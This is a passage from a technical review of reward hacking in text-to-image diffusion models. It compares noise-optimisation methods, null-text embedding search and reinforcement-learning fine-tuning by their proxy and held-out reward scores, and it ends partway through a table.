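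These runs are a stress test, because the reward was chosen to conflict with the prompt. Fine-tuning a model on a brightness reward would also push it to turn black ducks white.

Tang and colleagues optimised three rewards built from human judgements (Aesthetic, HPSv2 and PickScore) one at a time, and used the other two as held-out rewards. The noise became unusual much more slowly than under the brightness reward. They suggest that Aesthetic scores are low for images far outside the normal range, which removes some of the incentive to produce them. Still, when they optimised Aesthetic without the regulariser, HPSv2 and PickScore fell. With the regulariser, both stopped falling, and Aesthetic rose about as fast as before.

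The fall is good evidence that unregularised DNO hacks even a fairly well-behaved reward. The recovery is weaker evidence that the regulariser prevents this, because all three scorers build on CLIP and may share errors.

### MIRA's evidence against DNO

Zhai and colleagues found much worse hacking with the regulariser on. They compared DNO on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the larger SDXL with their own method, MIRA, which penalises changes in the distribution of images instead of unusual noise. Each search ran for 50 iterations. They used 100 denoising steps, twice as many as Tang and colleagues, so DNO had about twice as much noise to adjust.

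On 45 simple animal prompts, DNO raised the average Aesthetic score from 5.37 to 9.04. When asked for an image of a fly, it produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. When the reward was darkness and the prompt asked for a white cat, the image became almost completely black and the cat disappeared. Zhai and colleagues also rewarded images for compressing into small JPEG files. This reward has no usable gradient, but DNO can estimate one from the scores of slightly altered images. With this reward, it turned a blue pig and a yellow rabbit into nearly blank pictures.

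The average results show the same pattern. After optimising Aesthetic, DNO had the lowest CLIP score of the eight methods compared, 22.96, while best-of-50 had 24.07. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred DNO's image to the base model's on only 42% of prompts. Optimisation therefore raised the Aesthetic score by 3.7 points but left the images slightly worse than the base model's, which is reward hacking by even the strictest definition. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid oversaturated, oversharpened and unnatural images, which are faults that DNO tends to produce, but also to take the target reward into account, which should have helped DNO.

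Volunteers also preferred MIRA's images to DNO's, though less consistently. In a study with 100 volunteers, MIRA won 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion v1.5, where both methods optimised Aesthetic, but only 56% on SDXL, where the reward was HPSv2. Neither comparison was between images with equal reward scores. MIRA's average Aesthetic score on the animal prompts was 5.65, barely above the base model's, so on v1.5 the volunteers were mostly choosing between a lightly altered image and a heavily optimised one.

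Zhai and colleagues attribute the failures to drift away from the base model's images. They estimated the KL divergence between the images that the original and the optimised noise would give. Over the 50 iterations, it grew substantially for DNO but stayed near zero for MIRA, which directly penalises this estimate. They also compared each method's images with 900 ordinary ones using CMMD, a distance between sets of images. This comparison is more informative because neither method optimised CMMD, and it gave 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. DNO's drift also came with images that no longer followed their prompts and with low win rates.

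One of their arguments is weaker. DNO's Aesthetic score rose steeply when they used more denoising steps with the same number of iterations, which they call a hallmark of reward hacking. But each extra step adds noise to optimise, so any effective search of this kind should reach a higher score, whether or not the images get better.

### Is best-of-n really less hackable?

Zhai and colleagues consider best-of-n less hackable than DNO but also less flexible, because it relies on high-scoring images turning up by chance. They illustrate the trade-off with a diagram rather than testing it by comparing the two methods at the same reward. The closest they come to measuring it is comparing each method with the base model, using GPT-4o as the judge.

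| Reward optimised | Best-of-50: average reward | Best-of-50: preferred to base | DNO: average reward | DNO: preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 6.11 | 56% | 9.04 | 42% |
| Brightness | 0.11 | 76% | 0.95 | 76% |
| Darkness | 0.35 | 61% | 1.04 | 67% |

Best-of-50 did better only on Aesthetic, and with one comparison per prompt the difference would be about six of the 45 prompts. DNO had also gained about five times as much Aesthetic reward as best-of-50. A long gradient search can therefore leave images worse than a short best-of-n search does, but these figures don't show that DNO would have done worse if it had stopped at 6.11.

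Hwang and Sung also report no held-out rewards for best-of-n. On FLUX-schnell, best-of-60 raised the Aesthetic score from 5.99 to 6.53, and best-of-200 raised it to 6.65. Best-of-n is plausibly less hackable, mainly because it applies less optimisation pressure at any practical n, but none of these studies tested this at equal pressure.

### Changing the direction of each step

Hwang and Sung's method restrains the search with gradient preconditioning, which changes the reward's gradient before the search uses it so that each update itself resembles random noise. This differs from a regulariser, which adds a penalty that the optimiser has to balance against the reward.

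The method relies on a property of white noise, which has roughly equal strength at every spatial frequency. A reward gradient may be concentrated in a few frequencies, and repeated steps in that direction would build up a pattern in the noise. Hwang and Sung convert the gradient into its frequencies with a Fourier transform and divide these into blocks of 16. Within each block they find the nearest set of values y that satisfies

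Σ|y_j| = (√π/2)·16 and Σ|y_j|² = 16,

which are the averages for true Gaussian noise. Then they convert the result back and use it as the gradient. No single frequency can dominate an update, because these conditions limit each |y_j| to about 2.68. The full method applies the same correction to the noise itself after every update. The extra computation takes 0.04% of the running time on FLUX-schnell.

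They optimised Aesthetic for 200 iterations on FLUX-schnell and scored the images with three held-out rewards.

| Search | Aesthetic (optimised) | PickScore × 100 | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.99 | 21.92 | 0.296 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent, no restraint | 7.01 | 21.29 | 0.268 | 0.41 |
| With DNO's regulariser | 7.02 | 21.83 | 0.286 | 0.70 |
| Preconditioned gradient only | 8.65 | 21.76 | 0.289 | 0.77 |
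| Preconditioned gradient, noise also corrected | 8.91 | 22.03 | 0.299 | 0.85 |

Unrestrained gradient ascent clearly hacked the reward. The Aesthetic score rose by one point while all three held-out scores fell, and ImageReward halved. The ImageReward drop matters most because ImageReward has a different backbone and was the best at detecting malformed objects among the three scorers that Hong and colleagues tested. With DNO's regulariser, the search reached the same Aesthetic score with much less damage. Since the proxy reward was equal, the extra damage in the unrestrained run came from the path the search took through the noise.

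The full method gained almost three times as much Aesthetic reward with no loss on any held-out score, which seems to contradict the idea that a stronger search must hack more. An unrestrained search can in principle score at least as high, since it may use any noise, but it reached only 7.01 after 200 iterations. The restraint therefore improved the optimisation as well as the images.

The restraint has to be tight, though. When Hwang and Sung widened the blocks from 16 frequencies to 32,768, the search still reached 7.88, but HPSv2 fell to 0.262 and PickScore to 21.10, both slightly below their values with no restraint.

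These results don't show that preconditioning ends reward hacking. Aesthetic rose by 2.9 points, but the held-out scores barely moved. The images may have become more attractive in a way that only the Aesthetic score measures, or much of the gain may not reflect better images. Human ratings would help to decide. A larger test with 1,000 prompts and PickScore as the target is more encouraging. PickScore rose from 22.70 to 26.60 and HPSv2 from 0.286 to 0.315, while Aesthetic fell slightly from 5.71 to 5.62. But PickScore and HPSv2 could share errors.

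### Searching without gradients

Recent methods search without the gradient, mainly so that they can use pass-or-fail rewards such as GenEval. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) describes a search that tries several noise vectors at each denoising step, some drawn at random and the others close to the best one so far. The search keeps whichever vector leads to the highest-scoring prediction of the final image.

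ZeNO is a similar method for one-step generators, from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*. It starts from one noise vector z and makes 16 slightly altered copies,

z_n = √0.99·z + √0.01·ε_n,

where each ε_n is fresh Gaussian noise. It generates and scores an image from each copy, then computes

u = (1/16)·Σ (r_n − r̄)·ε_n,

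where r̄ is the average score. Changes that scored above average pull z towards them, and changes that scored below average push it away. The program adds a multiple of u and a little new noise, rescales z to its normal length √N, and repeats this 200 times, for a total of 3,200 images.

With SDXL-Turbo and PickScore as the proxy reward, ZeNO reached 23.43, about as high as a gradient-based sampler (23.35). Best-of-n with an equal number of images reached 23.08, and a random walk through the noise reached 21.65. ZeNO's success rate on GenEval's counting prompts was 96%, against 93% for best-of-n, but on prompts about the position of objects it was only 68%, against 90%. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower position result to ZeNO's dependence on its starting noise, since a series of small steps may never move far enough away from it.

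Kim and colleagues also suggest that gradients can respond to tiny features of an image that change the score without changing what the image shows. If so, averaging the scores of 16 altered images might make such features harder to exploit, and gradient-free search might hack less. Their experiments don't test this, because they measure only the optimised rewards and the diversity of the images. Diversity dipped slightly early in the search and then held steady, which rules out collapse to a single kind of image but not a flaw shared by many different images.

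Dropping the gradient doesn't keep the noise normal either. Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, replaced the true gradient of PickScore with an estimate from a small number of scored samples. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows with the number of noise coordinates, and one-step image models have many thousands. With far fewer samples, the errors pushed the noise away from its normal length, and the image collapsed. This damage isn't strictly reward hacking, because it comes from errors in the estimate and not from anything the reward model scores highly.

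Their method, ZeNOVA, updates the direction and the length of the noise separately, so that a bad estimate of the direction does less harm to the length. It also averages the reward over a wide neighbourhood at first and a narrower one later, and occasionally tries a completely fresh draw. Both ZeNO and ZeNOVA aim, approximately, to sample noise in proportion to

p(z)·exp(r(M(z))/λ),

where p is the Gaussian density. Passing such noise through the generator gives exactly the reward-tilted distribution with α = λ, the same target as fine-tuning with a KL penalty. ZeNO's published scores go beyond that target, because Kim and colleagues report the best reward each search found along the way. This adds a round of best-of-n selection, and with it some extra pressure on the reward model's errors.

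## What freezing the model protects, and which constraints work

Freezing the weights protects per-sample search from reward hacking much less than it might seem. Every image the search returns is one that the base model can produce from some noise, which need not be true after fine-tuning. This restriction could make search less hackable than fine-tuning, even though search optimises each output separately, but it is weak because a frozen model can turn sufficiently unusual noise into almost anything.

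### What frozen weights rule out

Freezing the weights can block reward hacking completely if the generator is rigid enough. Tang and colleagues give a toy example in which a diffusion model has learned to produce points on a horizontal line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the reward is a point's height. Changing the noise moves a point along the line but never lifts it, so the reward's gradient with respect to the noise is zero and the search never starts. Fine-tuning on the same reward could raise every point by adding a constant to its height.

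Image generators are far less rigid. In the sampler that DNO optimises, each denoising step has the form

x_{t−1} = μ_t(x_t) + σ_t·z_t,

where x_t is the partly denoised image, μ_t(x_t) is the network's estimate of the next one, z_t is fresh noise and σ_t is its strength. Suppose the search controls z_t. For any next image x_{t−1} whatsoever, the noise that produces it is

z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_t(x_t))/σ_t.

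If, near the end of sampling, the search chooses z_t to reach a particular image, the few remaining steps will change that image very little. So wherever σ_t is above zero, the frozen weights rule out almost no images and only determine how unusual the noise must be. Because late steps add only faint noise, reaching an image far from the network's estimate takes a z_t many times longer than any random draw.

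The protection therefore comes from the noise being ordinary, and a search must be designed to keep it that way. Freezing the model does limit the damage, because a bad search ruins only one image, whereas a badly fine-tuned model may repeat the same flaw for every user.

### Why typical noise has length √N

Each coordinate of Gaussian noise has mean 0 and variance 1, so its square has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared length is the sum of N independent squares, so it has mean N and standard deviation √(2N). The length is therefore about √N, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large N is. This gives 128 ± 0.7 for SDXL-Turbo, which has 16,384 coordinates, and 256 ± 0.7 for FLUX-schnell, which has 65,536.

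The density is highest at zero and is proportional to exp(−r²/2) at distance r, but the amount of space at that distance grows as r^(N−1). Their product peaks at r² = N − 1, where ReNO's length penalty is smallest, and falls steeply on both sides.

Length alone is a weak test of whether noise is typical. Suppose a search moves an ordinary SDXL-Turbo noise vector 10 units in one fixed direction. Its squared length rises by about 100, well within the normal variation of ±181. But random noise would move that far in a chosen direction only about once in 10²³ draws. If that direction happens to produce a flaw that the reward model scores highly, a length penalty will do little to prevent it.

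### DNO's probability regulariser

Tang and colleagues check more than the length. They divide the N noise values into m short vectors z₁, …, z_m of k values each, and measure two deviations:

D₁ = ‖(1/m)·Σ z_i‖ and D₂ = ‖(1/m)·Σ z_i z_iᵀ − I‖.

D₁ is near zero if the values average out to zero. D₂ is near zero if each has variance 1 and values in different positions within the short vectors are uncorrelated. Standard results on Gaussian vectors limit the probability that random noise deviates by more than a:

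Pr(D₁ > a) < p₁(a) = 2·exp(−m·a²/(2k)),

Pr(D₂ > a) < p₂(a) = 2·exp(−m·b²/2), with b = max(√(1 + a) − 1 − √(k/m), 0).

Both bounds are capped at 1. With 16,384 noise values and k = 2, a D₂ of 0.1 gives p₂ ≈ 0.02, and a D₂ of 0.2 gives about 10⁻¹¹. The regulariser adds the logarithms of these bounds to the reward, so the search maximises

r(M(z)) + γ·E[log p₁(D₁) + log p₂(D₂)].

The average is over random reorderings of the noise values, 100 at each update, because true Gaussian noise remains Gaussian in any order.

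The choice of k determines what the regulariser can detect. With k = 1, D₂ is |‖z‖²/N − 1|, which is another check on length. With a large k, there are too few short vectors for the bounds to be accurate. When Tang and colleagues rewarded dark images while prompting for white animals, k = 2 and k = 10 worked better than 1 or 100. They also had to choose γ for each kind of reward, and used 1 for brightness and 0.1 for the scorers built on human judgements. A larger γ reduced hacking but slowed the rise in reward.

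*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) compared several regularisers by starting FLUX from noise in a checkerboard pattern and optimising each regulariser without a reward. A checkerboard of +1s and −1s has a length of exactly √N, so a length penalty doesn't correct it. The length penalty and two others that ignore the arrangement of the values left strong traces of the checkerboard even after 10,000 updates. DNO's regulariser removed more of the pattern but left some visible structure and unnatural textures. A penalty on the strengths of the noise's spatial frequencies gave a clean image in about a fiftieth of the time.

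Hwang and colleagues found the same ranking when they optimised the Aesthetic score. Without a constraint, HPSv2 and ImageReward fell steadily as Aesthetic rose. Throughout the search, scores on all three measures were higher with the frequency penalty than with ReNO's or DNO's regulariser. But the penalty is soft, and they acknowledge that a low value doesn't guarantee Gaussian noise.

Hwang and Sung later built on this work with a preconditioning method that imposes the frequency conditions exactly. It barely changes ordinary noise. In a million random draws, the cosine similarity between a noise vector and its corrected version never fell below 0.988. Under optimisation, the method reached a much higher Aesthetic score than ReNO's penalty, the earlier frequency penalty or DNO's regulariser, and two measures of diversity stayed close to those of unoptimised images.

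Even this constraint leaves the search a lot of freedom. On FLUX-schnell, it fixes 4,096 quantities in a vector of 65,536 numbers, and it restricts how strong each frequency is but not how the frequencies line up. Many noise vectors satisfy the constraint but would almost never occur by chance. Good held-out scores suggest that the search found few harmful vectors among them, but this is an empirical result and could change with another reward or a longer search.

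### Can small changes in noise be dangerous?

Zhai and colleagues argue that no restraint on the noise can be enough. Their Proposition 1 states that two noises can be close together while the images they lead to have very different distributions. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, rely on a result that seems to point the other way. The data processing inequality says that if p and q are two distributions of noise, and g is any fixed generator, then

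KL(g(p)‖g(q)) ≤ KL(p‖q),

where g(p) is the distribution of images made from noise drawn from p. Passing both distributions through the same generator can make them harder to tell apart, but never easier. Eyring and colleagues use this to justify training a small network that adjusts the noise of a frozen model.

Both claims are true. Zhai and colleagues prove theirs with a toy sampler that has one coordinate. It starts from z and applies x_{t−1} = θx_t + ε_t for T steps, where θ is larger than 1 and each ε_t is random noise of variance σ². Two starting values z₁ and z₂ then give two distributions of final outputs, and the KL divergence between these is

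θ^(2T)·(θ² − 1)·(z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²·(θ^(2T) − 1)).

After many steps, the divergence is very nearly (θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)²/(2σ²). With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, it is 0.015 nats if θ = 2 and about 50 nats if θ = 100, so no single rule about distance in noise can cover every generator.

Now suppose the starting value is random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and someone moves its mean to 0.1. The two noise distributions differ by 0.005 nats, so by the data processing inequality the output distributions differ by at most 0.005 nats, even with θ = 100. Any particular output may change drastically, but the distribution of outputs stays almost the same because the sampler's outputs already varied that much.

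Proposition 1 compares individual noises, but the inequality compares distributions and gives no information about two individual noises, because the KL divergence between two different point masses is infinite.

The same problem arises when a search returns one optimised noise vector. The KL divergence between a single point and the Gaussian distribution is infinite, so the inequality puts no limit on how strange the image can be. The inequality does apply to a search run from many random starts, since the optimised noises then form a distribution, but the bound may be very loose. Moving every noise vector 10 units in the same direction gives a KL of 50 nats, and halving every coordinate of 16,384-dimensional vectors gives about 5,200 nats. If many starts lead to exactly the same noise, the KL is infinite again.

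Proposition 1 is also a weaker argument against noise constraints than Zhai and colleagues suggest. For any particular θ, the divergence still shrinks to zero as the two noises approach each other. The toy sampler is sensitive because it magnifies everything at every step, so with θ = 2 and 100 steps its outputs would be around 10³⁰ in size. A trained generator has to keep its images within a normal range, so it can't magnify in every direction. Tang and colleagues assume that the reward changes smoothly with the noise, and cite observations of real diffusion models. Zhai and colleagues show examples in which tiny changes to the starting noise gave clearly different images. Both can be right if the model's output changes smoothly with the noise but very quickly in some directions.

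An image can differ from the original without being worse. Two independent noise samples usually give very different images, and neither is the result of reward hacking. A good constraint has to keep the noise typical, and staying close to the original noise is only one way to do that.

### MIRA's image-space penalty

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the restraint should apply to the images. Their method, MIRA, changes the noise z to minimise

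−r(x₀) + β·KL(p(x₀|z)‖p(x₀|z₀)),

where z₀ is the original noise and x₀ the finished image. Nobody can calculate this KL for a real image model, so they replace it with something easier. They first note that the divergence between final images is no larger than the divergence between whole denoising paths, which follows from the data processing inequality, because the final image is a function of the path. Each step of the path is Gaussian, so they can then write its log-probability in terms of the score s, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the image. A diffusion network estimates such gradients anyway. The penalty becomes

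β·(S₀ − S), with S = Σ σ_t²·‖s(x_t|z)‖².

S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. The program computes it once, and then computes S again for each new image.

The KL in the first formula makes sense only while some of the noise remains random. In the toy proof, each starting value gives a spread of outputs because the later noise varies. In the experiments, Zhai and colleagues optimise all the noise, as DNO does, so a given z determines a single image. The KL between two different images is then infinite, even if they look almost identical. The toy formula likewise grows without limit as σ goes to zero. MIRA's penalty stays finite, so it can't approximate that KL in these experiments.

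What it measures instead isn't entirely clear. The derivation takes the score at each step to be the added noise divided by −σ_t, which makes each term of S the squared length of that noise. If the program uses the network's own estimate of the score, S reflects how much noise the network detects along the path. Either way, S₀ is a constant, so the penalty always pushes S upwards, even after S has passed S₀. A real KL divergence would never reward moving further away. MIRA may therefore work partly as another restraint on the noise, and it has to be judged by its results.

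Those results are good. In the human studies, volunteers chose the image they would rather receive, weighing aesthetics against faithfulness to the prompt as they saw fit, and a choice of neither or both counted as half a win. MIRA won 80.30% of comparisons with DNO on Stable Diffusion v1.5, 55.75% with DNO on SDXL, and 63.35% with ReNO on SDXL-Turbo. GPT-4o judged a wider range of methods on the 45 animal prompts, including three fine-tuned models, DDPO, Diffusion-DPO and D3PO. The last two learn from pairs of preferred and rejected images.

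| MIRA against | Type | Aesthetic | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | Gradient search | 80% | 78% | 64% |
| Best-of-50 | Sampling | 62% | 87% | 90% |
| DDPO | Fine-tuning | 60% | 73% | 83% |
| Diffusion-DPO | Fine-tuning | 62% | 91% | 93% |
| D3PO | Fine-tuning | 73% | 88% | 84% |
| FK-Steering, equal time | Particle sampling | 58% | 73% | 76% |
| DAS, equal time | Particle sampling | 38% | 80% | 78% |

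The brightness and darkness results are the most convincing because MIRA raised these rewards almost as much as DNO did, with about 87% of DNO's gain in brightness and 84% in darkness. Yet GPT-4o chose MIRA's images over the base model's on 91% and 89% of prompts, compared with 76% and 67% for DNO. The penalty seems to have prevented much of the damage with only a small loss of reward.

MIRA raised the Aesthetic score by only 0.28 points, and the obvious alternative is to stop DNO early. Tang and colleagues' version of DNO reached 5.75 after one minute, slightly above MIRA's 5.65 after five, although the two groups used different numbers of denoising steps. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping would improve prompt adherence but reduce the reward. However, they don't compare MIRA with a DNO run stopped at the same score, so the volunteers' preference for MIRA doesn't show that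 its penalty is the best way to optimise gently.

The comparison with DDPO is closer to a fair test of search against fine-tuning, because the two had nearly equal Aesthetic scores, 5.65 and 5.62. GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image on 60% of prompts, with a standard error of 5 points, and MIRA's CLIP score was higher, 25.96 against 24.90. This is mild evidence for restrained search. But neither method had much opportunity to hack the reward, because both had barely raised the Aesthetic score from the base model's 5.37. DDPO can raise it much further, and Tang and colleagues list a score of 7.18 for it.

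Hwang and Sung's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that constraints on noise are insufficient. With their noise constraint, the Aesthetic score rose by 2.9 points, about ten times MIRA's gain, with no loss on three held-out scorers. But they used a one-step generator, while MIRA's main experiments used 100 steps and optimised the noise at every one. A search can go wrong in many more ways with the longer sampler. Nobody has compared the two constraints on the same model, so noise constraints may suffice for few-step generators but fail for those with many steps.

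### Optimising the empty prompt

A search can also leave the noise random and optimise something else. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, do this by changing how the model represents an empty prompt. Most text-to-image models predict the noise in an image twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once with no text. They then exaggerate the difference:

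ε̃ = ε(φ) + s·(ε(c) − ε(φ)).

Here c is the prompt, φ is the null-text embedding (the list of numbers that stands for the empty prompt), and s is the guidance strength. If s = 5, the prediction without text has a weight of −4, so a small change to φ can alter the image considerably.

The method, Null-TTA, changes φ to a new embedding φ′ by gradient ascent. At each denoising step, it maximises

λ₁·r(x̂₀) − λ₂·w_t·‖ε̃(φ′) − ε̃(φ)‖² − (λ₂/(2σ_φ²))·‖φ′ − φ‖²,

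where x̂₀ is the model's current estimate of the finished image and w_t depends on the noise level. The middle term is the KL divergence between the denoising step with the new embedding and the same step with the old one. Unlike MIRA's KL, it is finite, because the noise stays random and both versions of the step are Gaussians of the same width. After each update, the program also tries three random continuations and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. The KL term doesn't charge for this selection.

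Kim and colleagues argue that the text embedding is a structured space in which changes have meaning, so the search can't exploit meaningless patterns as it can in noise. This is plausible but not guaranteed. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the null-text embedding contains 59,136 numbers, more than the 16,384 in the starting noise. The search changes those numbers directly, so the resulting embedding φ′ need not correspond to any text a person could write. Changing the embedding also changes the image that a given noise produces, so even with frozen weights, the result may be one the base model could not have made when run normally.

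They tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with PickScore as the proxy reward.

| Scorer | Base model | DNO | DAS | Null-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (optimised) | 0.218 | 0.289 | 0.258 | 0.315 |
| HPSv2 | 0.279 | 0.290 | 0.289 | 0.294 |
| Aesthetic | 5.232 | 5.075 | 5.382 | 5.431 |
| ImageReward | 0.339 | 0.396 | 0.871 | 0.946 |

DNO raised two of the three held-out scores, HPSv2 and ImageReward, which suggests that the images improved, although Aesthetic fell from 5.232 to 5.075. However, ImageReward rose little given the large gain in PickScore. DAS raised PickScore a little over half as much as DNO did, but raised ImageReward about nine times as much. Null-TTA did best on all four measures, which is further evidence that a better search method can reach a higher proxy reward without more hacking.

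In a blind study with 16 participants and 800 evaluations, people agreed with the held-out scores about the best method but not about the order of the other two. Null-TTA's image came first 42% of the time, DNO's 31% and DAS's 27%. DNO's average rank was also slightly better than DAS's, despite its much lower ImageReward. Held-out scores can evidently overstate the harm as well as fail to show it.

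Null-TTA is also faster than DNO. With HPSv2 as the target, both reached 0.375, but Null-TTA took under nine minutes per image and DNO took almost twenty. With more updates, Null-TTA reached 0.428 in 17 minutes, and its held-out scores fell only slightly. On the larger SDXL, increasing the maximum number of updates per denoising step from 25 to 45 raised PickScore from 0.266 to 0.282 and ImageReward from 1.22 to 1.28.

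Kim and colleagues include one fine-tuning method, TDPO, which was designed to resist over-optimisation. In their plots comparing it with test-time methods, Null-TTA achieves a better combination of target and held-out scores than TDPO when the target is HPSv2 or Aesthetic. But they say TDPO under-optimised, raising the target reward only a little. This is a reason to prefer Null-TTA to TDPO, but it is little evidence that fine-tuning is more prone to reward hacking. A cautious fine-tuning run that gains little reward has little chance to exploit the reward model, and a more aggressive run might have given a very different result.

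Optimising a text embedding isn't safe in itself, and Null-TTA's success seems to depend on its penalties too. Kim and colleagues varied these penalties while optimising HPSv2. With the default settings, HPSv2 reached 0.346 and the held-out ImageReward was 0.741. When they made the penalty on moving the embedding five times weaker, HPSv2 was about the same, at 0.340, but ImageReward fell to 0.303, slightly below the base model's 0.332. Puzzlingly, weakening both penalties fivefold did less harm, leaving ImageReward at 0.642.

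The timing of the penalty also matters. Kim and colleagues reduce λ₂ as denoising proceeds, because estimates of the finished image are unreliable at first and improve later. With their default schedule and 100 denoising steps, the penalty disappears after about 87 steps, just as the number of updates per step reaches its maximum. Removing it after about 44 steps instead raised HPSv2 from 0.346 to 0.399, but lowered Aesthetic from 5.45 to 5.27 and ImageReward from 0.74 to 0.70.

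Null-TTA still made images much worse than the base model's when the reward had little connection to image quality. When Kim and colleagues rewarded small JPEG files, Null-TTA reduced the average size from 81 to 34 kilobytes and DNO reduced it to 30. ImageReward fell from 0.34 to −0.89 with Null-TTA and to −1.54 with DNO, and PickScore, HPSv2 and Aesthetic all fell below the base model's values with both methods. Null-TTA did less damage than DNO for a similar reduction in file size.

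## How fine-tuning exploits a reward and changes the model

Fine-tuning can follow the same reward gradient as a search over the noise, but it changes the generator's weights, so its effects apply to every later prompt. Unlike a search, it also gives the developer a finished model to test before anyone uses it.

### Sending the reward's gradient into the weights

DRaFT and AlignProp send the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps, as DNO does, but use it to change the weights instead of the noise. If M_θ(z,c) is the image that a model with weights θ makes from noise z and prompt c, DNO changes z along ∇_z r(M_θ(z,c),c) for one image. DRaFT and AlignProp change θ along

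E_{c,z}[∇_θ r(M_θ(z,c),c)],

which is an average over many prompts and noise samples. Each update draws fresh noise, so the noise always stays ordinary. The network changes instead, and ordinary noise starts to produce unusual images.

Nothing in this formula limits how far the fine-tuned model can drift from the base model. The reward also has to be differentiable, which excludes useful checks such as object detection and text-reading accuracy (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*).

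### Policy gradients, from DDPO to Flow-GRPO

DDPO avoids the need for a reward gradient by treating each denoising step as a random choice. The network predicts the centre of a Gaussian distribution and the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from it, so every step has a probability π_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t,c). After scoring the finished image, DDPO moves the weights along

E[r(x₀,c)·Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t,c)].

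DDPO makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. It gives every step the same credit, even if only a few mattered. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of DDPO's reward hacking to this equal credit.

Newer image models often use flow matching, where the network learns a velocity that carries noise to an image. They usually sample without added randomness, which leaves DDPO no random choices to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Flow-GRPO* by adding noise at each step, with a correction that in theory leaves the distribution of images unchanged. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same conversion in DanceGRPO, a similar method. Training then repeats four steps:

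1. The model makes a group of images for one prompt, often 24.
2. The program scores them and computes each image's advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation), within the group.
3. It changes the weights so that the denoising steps behind above-average images become more probable, and those behind below-average images less so.
4. It clips the update, so that changing a step's probability beyond a set ratio brings no further gain.

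The KL penalty enters in the third step. The objective subtracts β times the KL divergence between each denoising step of the current model and the same step of the base model. Both are Gaussians of the same width, so the divergence is

‖μ_θ − μ_base‖²/(2σ_t²Δt),

where the μ's are the two centres, σ_t is the noise strength and Δt is the step size. By the data processing inequality, the sum of these divergences over the steps limits how far the distribution of finished images can move. That limit applies to the 10-step sampler used in training, though, and Liu, Liu and colleagues use 40 steps to make the final images.

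Clipping is a much weaker restraint, because many small updates can still move the model far from where it started. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that if every update uses fresh samples from the current model, clipping has no effect and only the KL penalty restrains the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also encourage hacking. In a group of two images, the better one gets the same advantage whether the scores differ by 0.5 or by 0.001, so training can amplify meaningless differences. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removed the division while training on an OCR reward, which measures how accurately a program can read the requested words in the image. Text accuracy barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92, and a held-out preference score, HPSv3, rose from 8.11 to 8.32. The base model had scored 9.70, so most of the drop in HPSv3 remained.

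### One style, empty backgrounds and less variety

The typical failures depend on what the reward measures. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that models trained on human-preference rewards kept reusing a few styles, colours and visual templates. Rewards that check specific facts, such as GenEval, usually led to worse hacking. The images contained the requested objects, but the backgrounds were simplified or missing.

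Other groups report similar images. When Neupane and colleagues used DDPO to raise the CLIP score for "a dog washing dishes", the pictures became cartoonish and over-saturated. In one of Zhu and colleagues' OCR runs, the scenes disappeared, leaving plain text on flat backgrounds. These examples fit the prediction that a model whose weights are shared across prompts will learn a few tricks that work on many of them.

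He and colleagues measured the damage in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training it with GRPO and no KL penalty. They scored diversity as the average distance between the features of images in a group.

| Reward used in training | GenEval | OCR accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR, 600 steps | 0.52 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
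| GenEval, 2,000 steps | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.73 | 15.60 |

Training on GenEval reduced diversity by 29%. Training on OCR also made the model worse at composing scenes, which the OCR reward does not measure.

When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained the same model on PickScore without a KL penalty, image quality did not fall on their held-out measures, but the images became much more alike.

The problem also occurs in 3D layouts. Neupane and colleagues trained a model that generates bedroom layouts, with a reward for placing a TV stand opposite the bed. When they used DDPO, the share of objects that collided with something rose from 54% to 63%.

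Some low held-out scores may be partly due to missing guidance, the technique that exaggerates a prompt's effect. Its absence may lower scores in a way that looks like hacking, or may make hacking easier. Zhu and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT, a faster reinforcement learning method that generates images without guidance, reached 0.97 on OCR while ImageReward fell from 0.87 to −0.81. Unguided images from the base model are also much weaker. AWM, a related method, had an ImageReward of −0.64 without guidance and 0.96 with it, at almost the same OCR accuracy.

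### Does a KL penalty prevent hacking or only delay it?

Liang and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty mainly delays hacking. In their experiments, the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at comparable rewards, images from runs with and without it showed similar faults. This comparison is qualitative, and it conflicts with scores from other experiments.

Liu, Liu and colleagues say that a KL penalty does not have the same effect as stopping early. With a suitable β, they could reach the same reward as an unpenalised run and keep the image quality, although training took longer. Zhu and colleagues list the scores for Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty. The held-out scores come from a separate set of prompts.

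| Reward used in training | KL penalty | Score on that reward | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
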